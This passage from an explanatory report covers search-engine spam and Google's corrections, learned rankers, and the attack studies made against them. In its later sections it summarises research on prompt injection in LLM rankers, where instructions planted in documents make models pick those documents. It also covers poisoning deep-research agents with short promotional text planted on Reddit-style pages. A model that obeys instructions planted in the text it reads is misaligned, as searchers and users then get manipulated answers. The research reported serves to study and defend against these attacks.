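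The December announcement gave more detail. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Announces December 2026 Core Update Ahead Of Rollout* (2026), the update was meant to improve personalized results and the ranking of content for longer, more complex questions. Google announced it before the rollout partly because of new rules from Britain's competition regulator. Google also clarified in May that its spam policies cover AI-generated answers, according to Daily Pakistan's report on the September update (2026).

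The evidence about which pages fell in November comes from consultants' samples, not from Google. Southern (2026), in *Google Confirms November 2026 Core Update Is Complete*, reported on six unnamed sites that the SEO consultant Lily Ray had charted. The folders that fell repeated one template thousands of times, for example with a page for every town that changed little except the town's name. Product and brand pages on the same sites held steady. Taylor (2026), in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, also described losses in templated folders. The comparison with Panda comes from the industry, and Taylor conceded that the weakest part of his forecast was its prediction of damage to whole sites.

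Results were more mixed in a larger sample. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Core Update Saw Blog Traffic Fall As Store Pages Gained* covered an analysis of 70 sites by TJ Digital, an SEO agency that had all 70 as clients. Clicks on blog articles fell by 13% in the first two weeks of the update compared with the two weeks before it, while clicks on product pages rose by 6%. Of the 62 sites with enough blog traffic to measure, blog clicks fell on 33 and rose on 22. The agency's founder, TJ Robertson, thought Google was judging each blog as a whole, because posts about what a business sold also lost clicks when most of its other posts were general explainers.

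Neither sample is random, and six sites can't show how many templated folders kept their rankings. Google also changed the model behind AI Mode, its chat-style search, two days into the update, but Robertson blamed the update for most of the losses because most of the pages that lost clicks had also dropped in the rankings. If the damage stopped at the folder, good pages elsewhere on a site were safer than they had been under Panda. But the owner in the earlier example would then have less to lose by adding a folder of mass-produced pages.

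### Which tactics came back

Keyword stuffing is the best candidate for a tactic that stopped working for good. It was still common enough in 2012 for Google to name it as a target of Penguin, and it remains in the spam policies along with hidden text and cloaking. That suggests people still try these tricks, but nothing in the coverage of the 2026 updates suggests that repeating a word can get a page to the top again. The fix probably lasted because it changed the reward itself, so that extra repetitions add almost nothing to a page's score.

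Mass production came back. The templated folders of 2026 closely resemble the overlapping articles that Google warned about in 2011, even though Google built two site-wide classifiers and wrote a new spam policy in between. Panda and its successors made bulk publishing riskier, but cheap pages were still worth making whenever their expected income exceeded their cost.

Google got better at repairing its policies and signals, though that doesn't mean fewer repairs are needed. Its policy on mass-produced content stopped depending on how the pages were made, and its policy on borrowed reputations stopped depending on what hosts said about themselves. Its engineers also retire signals that have become less effective, according to notes of the call with Nayak. Kim said that Google builds most signals by hand so that engineers know what to fix when something breaks.

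Generative AI made these pages cheaper to produce. If software can write an article for half a cent, when a student once charged 50 cents, then at one cent of revenue per visit the article pays for itself with its first visitor instead of its fiftieth. The operator can profit from much more obscure queries and can afford to lose most of the pages to a spam update. According to the notes of the call with Kim, people still complain about page quality, and AI makes it worse.

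Fluent generated text also weakens some of the old evidence of quality. In its 2011 questions, Google asked about spelling mistakes, careful editing and signs of haste. These were useful clues when a well-edited article usually meant that somebody had spent time on it, but software can now produce clean prose without that effort. This matters because "most of Google's quality signal is derived from the webpage itself", according to the court's finding in the antitrust case, as quoted by PPC Land. In its 2022 guidance, Google put more weight on first-hand expertise, such as having actually used a product. But a generated page can claim that its author used the product, and the text may look the same whether or not anyone did, so a search engine needs evidence from someone other than the page's owner to tell the difference.

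## Whether learned ranking models and AI answers are harder to game

BM25 limits how much repeating a word can raise a page's score, and because engineers wrote that limit, they can read it and change it. A neural ranking model, a trained network that scores how well a document answers a query, instead learns its rules from examples. It can match a page to a query even if they share no words, but it can also fail in ways that nobody has listed.

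Learned models rank pages that nobody has manipulated much better than BM25 does, but in experiments researchers have fooled most of the learned models they attacked, sometimes with plain keyword stuffing. These results give little support to any hope search companies have that a learned model would judge relevance too well for spammers to fool, and that the correction loop would therefore slow down.

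### Two ways to score a page

Google's engineers typically build a signal by looking at data, choosing an S-shaped curve and working out where its threshold should be, according to the U.S. Department of Justice exhibit that records the call with HJ Kim. A simple curve of this kind is

s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−(x − t)))

where x is the raw measurement and t is the threshold. A page that measures 5 scores 0.88 if the threshold is 3, but only 0.12 if it is 7. An engineer who finds that spam pages have reached 5 can raise the threshold and work out in advance which other pages will lose by it.

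RankEmbed, by contrast, is a learned signal. The notes of the call with Pandu Nayak, another U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, describe it as a dual encoder, which turns the query into one list of numbers and the document into another. The score is the dot product of the two lists. Suppose the query "descale kettle" becomes (0.8, 0.6), a page about removing limescale from an electric jug becomes (0.7, 0.6), and a page about kettle drums becomes (−0.3, 0.5). The first page scores 0.56 + 0.36 = 0.92 and the second scores −0.24 + 0.30 = 0.06, even though only the second contains the word "kettle". Real lists have hundreds of numbers, and nobody decided what any of them should stand for, so if the page about kettle drums ranked first, engineers would have no threshold to adjust to correct it.

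Other models process the query and the document together and compare each word of one with each word of the other. This is more accurate but slower, because the network must run for every query-document pair. Engines therefore tend to use a quick method like BM25 to find a shortlist and a network to reorder it.

Engineers often train these networks on pairs of documents, one more relevant than the other. A common rule penalizes the network by

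max(0, 1 − s⁺ + s⁻)

where s⁺ is the score of the more relevant document and s⁻ the score of the other. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.4, the penalty is 0.4, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Once the better document leads by a full point, the penalty is zero.

### The case for learning

The gain in accuracy is large. *Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) compared ranking methods on the TREC Deep Learning 2019 benchmark, a set of queries for which people have judged the relevance of many passages. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant results are nearer the top of the first ten. BM25 scored 0.497, and a small neural model called MiniLM scored 0.743.

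This narrows the tracking gap even when no one is spamming. It also gives honest writers less reason to distort their pages. Whoever writes the limescale page doesn't have to work the word "kettle" into every paragraph, because the network can identify the page's topic without the repetition.

Engineers can also retrain a network when abuse changes. According to the notes of the call with Nayak, Google trained RankEmbed on a sample from a single month of search data and has needed less and less data for its learned models. That suggests it could retrain them fairly often. But new data help only if something in them marks the abusive pages as bad. A network trained to predict clicks would learn to favor pages that attract clicks, including misleading ones. Nayak said Google avoids simply predicting clicks because people can easily manipulate them. RankEmbed can also do poorly on rare queries,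 which have become more profitable to target now that pages can be generated cheaply.

It is tempting to add that a network which understands meaning will see through keyword stuffing. The networks that researchers have tested did not.

### What the attack experiments found

In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked a version of BERT, Google's language model, that they had trained to rank web documents. The attack relied only on the order of the results, without access to the scores or the network's internals. They trained a substitute model on that order, used it to find the words that most affected a document's rank, and replaced some of them with synonyms. The substitute was trained, much as a real ranker is, with a penalty for failing to put relevant documents ahead of others. The attack then used the same kind of penalty to choose changes to the document that would improve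 its position, while keeping the model fixed.

The researchers tried this on 200 queries from MS MARCO, a collection built from real Bing searches. For each query, they used nine documents ranked between 11th and 100th. They compared the method with crude stuffing, which overwrote a stretch of the document with words from the query.

| | Original documents | Stuffed with query words | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|
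| Share that rose in the ranking | – | 93.1% | 96.7% |
| Share of words changed | – | 12.8% | 4.0% |
| Human judgments that nobody had tampered with the document | 88% | 6% | 85% |
| Share flagged by a spam detector at its strictest setting | – | 99.4% | 19.2% |

Stuffing documents with the query's words worked on BERT almost as well as PRADA, the more sophisticated attack. It worked better on shorter passages, raising the rank of 99.5% of them, compared with 91.4% for PRADA. But a separate spam detector caught stuffing by measuring how heavily a document used the query's words. PRADA's advantage was that it could get past both the detector and human readers.

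The 96.7% success rate should be read with care, because even a move from 60th to 59th counted as a success. Human judges also found that PRADA's documents kept only part of their original meaning, with an average score of 1.37 out of 2. The attack checked the new ranking after each replacement, which is quick in a laboratory but slow for a site owner who has to wait for a search engine to revisit the page.

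Liu and colleagues went further and trained a copy of the ranker from its lists of results. Their copy of MiniLM agreed with the original on about 77% of the top ten. They then used the copy to write six-word phrases for passages near the bottom of a list of 1,000. In their main result, nearly 98% of these passages rose and nearly 40% reached the top 100. Against MiniLM, phrases written with the copy of MiniLM got 20.4% of the passages into the top 100.

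The crude method was again stronger. Putting the query in front of a passage raised the rank of every passage tested. With a larger version of BERT as the ranker, it raised passages by 950 places on average and put 74% of them in the top 20. *Order-Disorder* describes stuffing as less effective in practice because engines combine neural networks with other defenses, and *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise credits spam detectors with generally filtering it out. Simpler checks running alongside learned models may therefore account for much of the resistance to stuffing that people attribute to the models.

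### Language models as rankers

More recent systems ask a general-purpose language model which of several documents best answers a query. The model has to follow the search system's instruction while reading documents that strangers wrote, and some of those documents may contain instructions too.

*The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of instructions planted in documents that a model had not chosen. The first told the model to choose the document containing it, and the second to use different criteria for relevance. The researchers ran up to 4,096 trials for each combination of model and method. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini compared two documents, it switched to the one with the planted instruction 99% of the time with the first kind and every time with the second. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B switched in at least 99% of trials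 with either kind.

They also measured the damage to whole rankings. BM25 retrieved 100 candidates for each query, the researchers planted text in every candidate that human judges had marked irrelevant, and a language model reordered the candidates. The table gives nDCG@10 for some of the models, with the text in one of the two positions the researchers used.

| Ranker | No attack | Told to choose the document | Told to use new criteria |
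|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 0.506 | – | – |
| Flan-T5-XL (3 billion parameters) | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.232 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.090 | 0.172 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.746 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.098 |

Under attack, the three best models did far worse than if the system had kept BM25's order. The test is close to a worst case, since it assumes that every irrelevant page is manipulated and no relevant page is. The passages were also short, and the attacks tended to succeed less often in collections with longer documents.

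Larger models were mostly easier to hijack, but there were exceptions. For example, one attack succeeded against the smallest Qwen3 model 99.9% of the time. The attacks barely changed Gemma-3-1B's rankings, but those rankings were very poor to begin with. A plausible explanation is that the attacks exploit the same skill that makes a language model a good ranker, which is following instructions in ordinary language. Keyword stuffing can game a keyword formula, but the formula doesn't follow instructions, so these attacks wouldn't work on it.

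Flan-T5 is the encouraging exception. Attacks on Flan-T5-XL succeeded only about 3% of the time, and its ranking quality was just 0.05 below that of the best model in the table. It uses an older design in which one part of the network reads the whole input in both directions before another part produces the answer, and Yin and colleagues think this probably explains its resistance. But their test has the same weakness as TrustRank's, because they reused attack texts that an earlier study had designed for other models.

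### When authors compete for the same query

Laboratory attacks usually make one attempt against a ranker that doesn't change, whereas real site owners watch each other and try again. Researchers have studied this repeated behavior with ranking competitions. *CSP* (2025), which describes software for simulating these competitions, explains how they work. Each game has one query. Every player starts with a document, sees how the engine ranked it and what the other players wrote, and revises it for the next round.

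*Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) describes one such contest, in which students wrote texts of up to 150 words and earned bonuses to their course grades for ranking well. Each game included two students and a program designed to raise a document's rank while preserving its quality.

The best-known finding comes from Raifer and colleagues' earlier competitions, where losing players copied the features of winning documents, as *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) recounts. The same thing has happened in contests between people and programs and between programs alone, and over time the documents become more alike.

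This can widen the tracking gap even if every author is honest. If the top page about kettles recommends vinegar and nine others copy it, all ten may score well, but a searcher who doesn't want to use vinegar won't find an alternative among them. Copying also spreads the ranker's biases. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* cites evidence that language-model rankers favor text written by language models. If so, an author who imitates the top-ranked page may end up letting a model write the page.

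*Competitive Retrieval* (Raiber, 2024) examines authors who want one document to rank for several queries, as most site owners do. It shows that there may be no equilibrium, meaning a set of documents such that no author could gain by changing only their own. Authors might then keep revising indefinitely, even if the search engine never changed how it ranks pages.

Students writing short texts for grades are a rough stand-in for businesses. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) compared the students' texts with pages in ClueWeb09, a large web archive, and found that some of the pages' changes over time matched those in the competitions. The paper had no concrete evidence that the pages' authors were trying to rank for the queries in question.

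### Keeping the parts readable

Kim said Google engineers build signals by hand so that they can see what to fix. He named two exceptions, RankBrain and DeepRank, which are learned. Microsoft, he said, instead used machine learning to build very complex systems that were hard to fix, and he thought deep learning had made the problem worse.

According to the notes of the call with Nayak, Google uses more than 100 raw signals, and an internal debugging tool shows how each result scored on each of the main signals. Engineers can compare two results to see which signal made the difference. Nayak also described the main signals as sums of the logarithms of raw signals. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the raw signals, so a page gains little by inflating just one.

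One of Nayak's stories shows why it helps when a signal measures one identifiable thing. An early signal compared how often a link was clicked with how often Google showed it. Engineers found that the link's position biased the result, since the first result for "currency conversion" might get more clicks than an equally good second one. Using the signal would have reinforced the existing order, so an engineer modified it to account for position. The same bias would have been harder to find, and even harder to remove, if it had been spread across millions of weights.

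These are notes of conversations between Google's engineers and Google's own expert, not sworn testimony. Google was resisting remedies that would have made it share data with competitors, so it had a reason to stress how much skill went into its signals. The comparison with Microsoft is Google's opinion of a rival.

Still, according to the notes, Google found that it could break DeepRank's output into components that resembled its traditional signals, and that combining these with the traditional signals gave better results. Kim described a newer system, eDeepRank, as an attempt to make signals from language models more transparent in the same way, though he knew few of its details. An internal Google document from around 2020, quoted in US Department of Justice slides, suggests that readable signals weren't obviously worse. Its author had not yet seen a deep learning model "as powerful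 as NavBoost", a signal based on counts of what searchers click.

That evidence is getting old. In January 2025, Nayak said Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models in a more prominent role. Google may be moving away from the method that made faults traceable.

### Getting into the answer

Search engines and chatbots now often answer questions in prose. Typically, software runs one or more searches and passes some of the results to a language model, which writes an answer that cites them. Ranking still matters because it determines which pages the model receives. But a page's owner can now benefit without anyone visiting the page, if the answer recommends the owner's product.

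Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means changing web content so that AI-written answers cite or recommend it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) summarizes work by Aggarwal and colleagues, who framed GEO as an optimization problem and found that authoritative wording, citations, quotations and statistics could affect whether a source appeared in an answer. These features are reasonable signs of a careful page, but they are also easy to add to a careless one.

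Companies soon found an even simpler method, which was to publish lists of the best products in their own field and rank themselves first. Ray, in *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, wrote that such lists had been highly effective in both ordinary results and AI answers. Search Engine Journal described companies agreeing to include each other in their lists and compared this to trading links. Link farm owners made similar deals when they formed alliances.

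In May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers. The first spam update after the change came in June (Southern, 2026, *Google Spam Update Rolls Out, AI Manipulation In Scope*). A rule against manipulating answers is only useful if Google can find the manipulation, and Southern cites work by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech as a reason to doubt that Google can detect it at the source (2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*).

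### One sentence on somebody else's page

Zhang and colleagues studied deep-research agents, which break a question into many searches and write a long report from the results. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, the same few discussion threads and videos kept turning up, so running many searches may not protect against a single bad page. One system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. Pages that the public can write on made up 17% to 23% of the web addresses that three open systems retrieved.

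The researchers tested the effect of adding about 13 promotional words to one of these pages. They edited the search results before the three systems received them, without changing the real web. When an altered result reached a system, the finished report named the promoted product or business 38% to 51% of the time. The rate across all reports was 22% to 37%, because the altered result didn't always reach the system.

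Longer source texts didn't weaken the effect much. When the systems received full Reddit threads with about 130 promotional words at the end, those words made up less than 4% of all the text the systems retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports that drew on those threads still named the product. The topic mattered more. Across the three systems, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of the reports whose searches returned the altered page, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0% to 30%.

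The three systems were research software. The researchers couldn't attack commercial products without putting false content on the live web, so they counted those products' citations instead. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from publicly writable pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. This suggests that OpenAI's product was much less exposed, but pages that a system doesn't cite can still influence it.

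None of the defenses they tried was convincing:

- **Looking for odd text.** Some older attacks produced gibberish that a language model could flag as improbable. The promotional sentences were more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments, so a filter of this kind would have removed the honest comments first.
- **Looking for odd reports.** An altered report resembled the clean report on the same question more closely than clean reports on a topic resembled each other. This comparison is a little generous to the attack, since those clean reports answered different questions. But it makes sense that one added recommendation would be hard to spot in a page of sound ones.
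- **Blocking publicly writable sites.** This stopped the attack. It also removed about a sixth of one system's sources, including the firsthand experience that people go to Reddit for. The measured loss of quality was tiny, from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale, although the researchers doubted that their measures could detect what was missing.

They also considered training a classifier to recognize planted promotion. Nobody has the labeled examples it would need, it would always lag behind new techniques, and it would wrongly flag people who recommended a product because they liked it.

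*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) proposes having the model consult a library of past experience before it writes its answer. The model then sorts the sources into those to use, those to use only as a fallback, and those to ignore. If the library is in plain language, an engineer could read and correct it, which isn't true of a network's weights. But the model judges sources only from the text of the search results and the library, so it may find no sign of manipulation in a plausible sentence added to a real discussion.

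Google's usual penalties don't work well against this abuse. Google can demote a site that a spammer owns or a respected site that rents out its reputation. Here the page belongs to Reddit or Wikipedia, whose owners gain nothing from the planted sentence, and demoting it would mostly punish the people who wrote the rest. Volunteer moderators, who don't work for the search company, are best placed to remove the sentence. After a draft of the Cornell Tech paper became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements changed their rules and reported that people were already attempting such attacks. In the paper's simulated attack on 460 questions about supplements, 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

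### Does a new format restart the loop?

*John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports a prediction by Mueller, a Google employee who often speaks to site owners, that systems will eventually catch AI spam. When asked about lists and other tricks for AI search, Mueller said "none of this is new" and compared mass-produced AI content to keyword stuffing and white text. Google would like site owners to believe that cheating is futile, so his prediction is not independent evidence.

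The self-promotional lists do offer some evidence for it, however. Ray saw visibility fall sharply at several large brands from January 2026, and many of them had published such lists. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports her later measurement of 100 searches for business software. Of the Google AI answers that cited a company's list, 83% left that company out of their recommendations. Google's system was evidently still using information from the lists, but it seldom adopted a company's ranking of itself.

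Ray sells advice on search and spends much of her time on sites that Google has demoted, so she benefits when companies worry about demotion. Her searches also covered only one kind of product. The 83% figure is less discouraging than it seems, because a company that appears in the other 17% of answers got those recommendations for the cost of one web page. To tell whether the lists are still worth publishing, we would need to know how often similar companies without lists get recommended.

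Corrections to search ranking also protect AI answers to some extent. An AI answer that draws on search results benefits from years of work against link farms and content farms, because most of those pages never reach the model. According to Search Engine Land, Ray presumed that Google's demotions would also make the lists less visible in other companies' systems that use Google's results, probably including ChatGPT. Google has also been releasing spam updates more often, with those in 2026 starting 92, 55 and then 37 days apart.

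The loop of gaming and correction therefore starts again only for the parts that are new. Learned rankers largely fix the old problem of good pages ranking low because they use different words from the searcher. They don't reliably prevent keyword stuffing, and they are newly vulnerable to small changes of wording and, in the case of language models, to instructions hidden in the page. AI answers can also be manipulated by a sentence planted on a page that honest people wrote.

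Correction also depends on someone noticing the spam. A searcher who opened a keyword-stuffed page in 2005 could see at once that it was bad. When an AI system uses a spammer's sentence in an answer, it rewrites the sentence in the same clean prose as the rest and cites a real discussion, so the searcher, who is best placed to complain, may never notice the problem.

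## Secret ranking signals and attempts to reverse engineer them

Google's engineers can look up which signals put one page above another, but site owners can't. Google told Britain's competition regulator that it publishes best practices, technical requirements and spam policies. It doesn't publish the exact measurements behind the ranking score or how much each one counts, partly because it expects people would use them to manipulate results.

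### What secrecy gains and costs

Secrecy makes a signal more expensive to inflate. Suppose a site owner could make 30 plausible changes at $100 each, but only three affect the ranking. An owner who knows which three spends $300, while one who doesn't may have to spend $3,000 trying all 30. By then the engineers may have changed the signal.

The delay helps even if spammers always discover the secret eventually. In the kettle example, the tracking gap was 3.0 while spammers exploited the ranking and 1.4 after a repair. If spammers need four months to find each new exploit and engineers need two months to fix it, the average gap is (4 × 1.4 + 2 × 3.0) / 6, or about 1.9. If secrecy lengthens the four months to ten, the average falls to about 1.7.

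But secrecy can also slow repairs. Outsiders who don't know what a signal measures can't point out that it measures the wrong thing, and the owner of a demoted site can't easily show that the demotion was a mistake. If engineers then take four months to fix each exploit instead of two, the average gap goes back up to about 1.9, which cancels the benefit of secrecy.

Secrecy also favors people who can afford experiments. A consultancy with 1,000 client sites can run the $3,000 of tests once, for $3 per site, while a single shop must pay the full amount. Spammers with many disposable sites also have an advantage, because losing a few does them little harm. British businesses told the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that uncertainty about rankings held them back from investing.

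Cryptographers usually follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. This works because a key is random, honest outsiders don't need to know it, and its owner can replace it without changing what the system does. A ranking signal differs on all three points. It has to be related to usefulness, so a thoughtful outsider can often guess it. Honest sites are supposed to score well on it, and replacing it changes the results. Every results page also reveals something about it.

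Some repairs meet Kerckhoffs's standard. BM25's cap on the score from repeated words and the removal of a link farm's baseline score still work when spammers know about them, because they limit what a spammer can gain. There is no such limit on the gain from faking signs of careful editing, so those signs are good evidence only while few people fake them.

### Working out the signals from outside

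The simplest way to look for a signal is a correlation study, which collects results for many queries and checks what the higher-ranking pages have in common. These studies can easily mislead. Imagine an engine that ranks pages about household appliances by their links and ignores their length. People who have tested an appliance tend to write long pages that other sites link to. Suppose 40% of testers' pages reach the top ten for their query, whether they are long or short, compared with 10% of other pages. A correlation study would then find that long pages rank higher, even though length has no effect on ranking.

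| | Long pages in the top ten | Short pages in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Author tested the appliance | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Author did not | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All pages | 34 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

Long pages are about twice as likely as short ones to reach the top ten results, but making a page longer doesn't affect its ranking. A site owner who trusts a study that reports this correlation will add filler, which wastes the owner's time and the reader's.

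A controlled test avoids this mistake. The owner picks half of a set of similar pages at random, changes one thing on them, and compares them with the other half. In the example, the test would show that adding filler makes no difference. But the test can miss a real effect if Google scores the whole site, because a change to half the pages may then affect both halves equally. According to the notes of the call with Kim, Google largely scores page quality this way. The method also needs many similar pages, so it suits a large retailer with thousands of them better than a local plumber who may have six.

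Patents and research papers show what a company has considered, but not what it uses. Before the November 2026 core update, Search Engine Journal's *What To Expect From Google's Next Search Ranking Update* (2026) used patents, research papers and Google's revised guidance to predict that the update would put more emphasis on user satisfaction and authentic content, and might add new quality algorithms. The article also correctly predicted that the update would arrive before the holidays, but it based that on Google's past habits. Google didn't say what the update changed, so outsiders can't easily check the other predictions.

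Practitioners also monitor updates with third-party tools that measure how much search results move from day to day. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Ranking Volatility Calm Before The Storm* (2026) reported that most of these tools showed little movement after the November update ended. The tools can show when results moved but not which signal was responsible, because a core update can change several systems at once.

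Other events can distort a comparison of a site's traffic before and after an update. Google advises site owners to wait a full week after the rollout ends, then compare that week with one before the rollout began. For the November update, the first full week afterwards was November 25 to December 1, which included Thanksgiving, Black Friday and Cyber Monday, as Search Engine Journal's *Google's November 2026 Core Update Starts Rolling Out* (2026) had warned. A toy shop whose visits doubled that week might credit the update for an increase caused by Christmas shopping. Waiting longer might not help, because the December update could start as early as the last day of that week, according to Search Engine Journal.

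### When people guess the rule wrongly

Practitioners will therefore get some signals wrong. Their mistakes may help a search company, since a spammer who inflates the wrong signal wastes money. But *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows that wrong guesses can also harm the designer of a rule.

They study rules that accept or reject people, such as loan applicants. Acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and rejection is worth −1, so applicants will spend up to 2 on changing their details to get accepted. If the lender publishes its rule f, they make the cheapest change that satisfies it. If the lender keeps f secret, they work out a guess f̂ from other people's results and make the cheapest change that satisfies the guess. The *price of opacity* is

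err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where the first term is the share of applicants the lender misjudges when they respond to their guess, and the second is the share when they respond to the real rule. If the price is positive, secrecy has made the lender's decisions worse.

An example based on the set-up of their synthetic experiment shows how large it can get. Applicants' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those who score at least 0 would repay. Raising a score by one point costs 1. The lender expects applicants to inflate their scores by up to 2 points, so it sets the bar at 2. If the lender publishes the bar, it makes no mistakes, because everyone who starts between 0 and 2 moves up to 2 and gets a loan, while nobody below 0 finds it worth trying.

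If the bar is secret and applicants believe it is 1.9, those who start between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores only to 1.9 and fail. Those between 1.9 and 2 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and fail too. The guessed bar misclassifies only 0.6% of the original scores, but the lender turns away 48% of all applicants, every one of whom would have repaid. Guessing too high does less harm. If applicants believe the bar is 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1 give up, and the lender wrongly turns away 4%.

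The general result concerns the people whose outcome depends on whether they respond to the real rule or the guess. Call this group E. Everyone in E passes when the lender publishes the rule and fails when it doesn't. The price of opacity must be positive if

P(E) > 2 × err(f, f)

where P(E) is the share of applicants in E. For some people in E, secrecy turns a correct decision into a mistake. For the others, it corrects a mistake the lender would have made under a published rule, so this second group can't be larger than err(f, f). If E is more than twice that size, secrecy must cause more mistakes than it corrects.

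The researchers also applied a rule designed to withstand gaming to 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Keeping the rule secret raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants could learn from only a few other cases, and by about 4 points when they could learn from 4,096. With few cases to learn from, about half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed under a published rule failed. One applicant would have qualified with her original details, but nearly all her contacts had been refused loans, so she changed them and was refused too. Newcomers to SEO could make the same kind of mistake.

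Secrecy can still help in some cases, which Ghalme and colleagues describe as having a negative price of opacity. Their condition for showing that secrecy does harm is hard to meet when a rule can't withstand gaming. If publishing a signal would make 30% of decisions wrong, E would have to include more than 60% of people. Search results also have a fixed number of top places, so telling every good site how to qualify wouldn't get them all in. The case for publication is strongest for rules that honest sites can break by accident and that spammers gain little from knowing.

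### What the leaks revealed

Hardt and colleagues warned in 2016 that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", partly because information may leak (quoted in Ghalme and colleagues). Since then, there have been two large leaks from search engines.

In January 2023, an archive of source code from the Russian search company Yandex appeared online. SEO specialists found a list of 1,922 ranking factors in it, including measures of links and clicks. Many were marked as unused or out of date. Yandex confirmed that the code came from an internal repository but said it differed from the current version. After its own review, Yandex admitted that staff had sometimes used manual patches to correct errors in its services, which outsiders would have been unlikely to discover otherwise.

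In May 2024, the SEO specialists Rand Fishkin and Mike King publicized about 2,500 pages of internal Google documentation that had accidentally become public. The pages described more than 14,000 attributes, which are fields for storing information about things like pages, links and clicks. They gave no weights and generally didn't show which fields affected ranking. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete or outdated information.

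Several fields seemed to contradict public statements by Google's representatives. They had denied that Google used an overall authority score for websites, but the documentation listed a field called siteAuthority. They had played down the role of clicks, but it listed several kinds of click count connected with NavBoost, which Nayak had already testified about in 2023. They had also denied that Google held back new sites, but one field recorded a site's age to help isolate new spam. This doesn't prove that they lied, because Google may store a field without using it for ranking, and the denials about authority may have referred to a well-known score from the SEO company Moz.

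The leaks are a weak test of whether secrecy is the main thing protecting search results. If it were, results should have got worse after the leaks, and there is no good evidence that they did. But spammers who read the Google documents still didn't know how much any signal counted, and much of the Yandex code was old. Google also launched AI Overviews, its AI-written answers, across the United States in May 2024, which would confuse any comparison of results before and after the Google leak.

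### The American order to share data

American courts have also pushed Google to disclose more, for the sake of competition. Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and in September 2025 he ordered it to give qualified competitors some data from its search index and some data about how people use its results. The order doesn't require Google to publish its ranking formula.

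Google objected that sharing the data could help spammers, particularly because the index data include spam scores. The objection has some merit, since the PRADA attack needed only the order of a ranker's results, and an attacker could use spam scores to see more directly which pages a detector misses. But Google has to share the scores only with approved companies, so the risk depends on how well those companies protect them.

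Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing until the appeal was over. The Justice Department filed its own appeal in February.

### Britain's rule on advance notice

The CMA has focused on whether site owners get enough warning of ranking changes. Google handles more than 90% of searches in the United Kingdom, and businesses had complained that it changed its rankings without enough notice. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains the rules the regulator imposed in June 2026, which take effect on December 17.

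The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to rank unpaid results, including those within AI answers, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Google can't consider whether a site advertises with it or has withheld content from its AI features. It must also give notice of two kinds of change.

| Change | Example given by the CMA | Minimum notice |
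|---|---|---|
| Site owners can act to avoid or reduce its effect | The site reputation abuse policy | 30 business days |
| Rankings may shift significantly, and Google can explain what is changing and why | The introduction of BERT | 15 business days |

The CMA's fair ranking requirement doesn't make Google's ranking algorithm public, as Search Engine Journal pointed out. Google doesn't have to give notice of minor everyday improvements. When it gives notice of a change to the main ranking criteria, it should explain the objective of the change, "but not any proxy signals relied on to inform ranking scores", according to the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement*. Google can also withhold information that could lead to manipulation. It had asked for both exceptions.

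Under the rule, Google therefore has to describe its target but can hide the proxy. This division is sensible because an honest site can use the target to decide what to improve, while a spammer would much rather know the proxy. The protection is only partial, since people who know the target also know where to start looking for the proxy.

Notice can also prolong abuse, because people who profit from a loophole can keep using it for the 30 business days, or six weeks, before a change takes effect. Google argued that long delays would expose users to more spam and malware, and proposed the shorter period for changes that site owners can't do much about. The CMA agreed. It also dropped a draft category for changes made to meet a specific policy objective, such as preventing spam, but a new spam policy still needs 30 business days' notice if site owners can act on it.

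Google began to comply before the deadline. On November 24, 2026, it published pages on its ranking principles, advance notice and feedback, which Search Engine Roundtable lists in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles* (2026). The same day, it announced the December core update before the rollout began. Google had repeatedly said it didn't announce core updates in advance, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Preannounces December 2026 Core Update* (2026). A year earlier, Mueller had said giving a fixed date in advance was impossible, according to the Polish article *Google zapowiada z wyprzedzeniem grudniową aktualizację wyszukiwarki* (2026).

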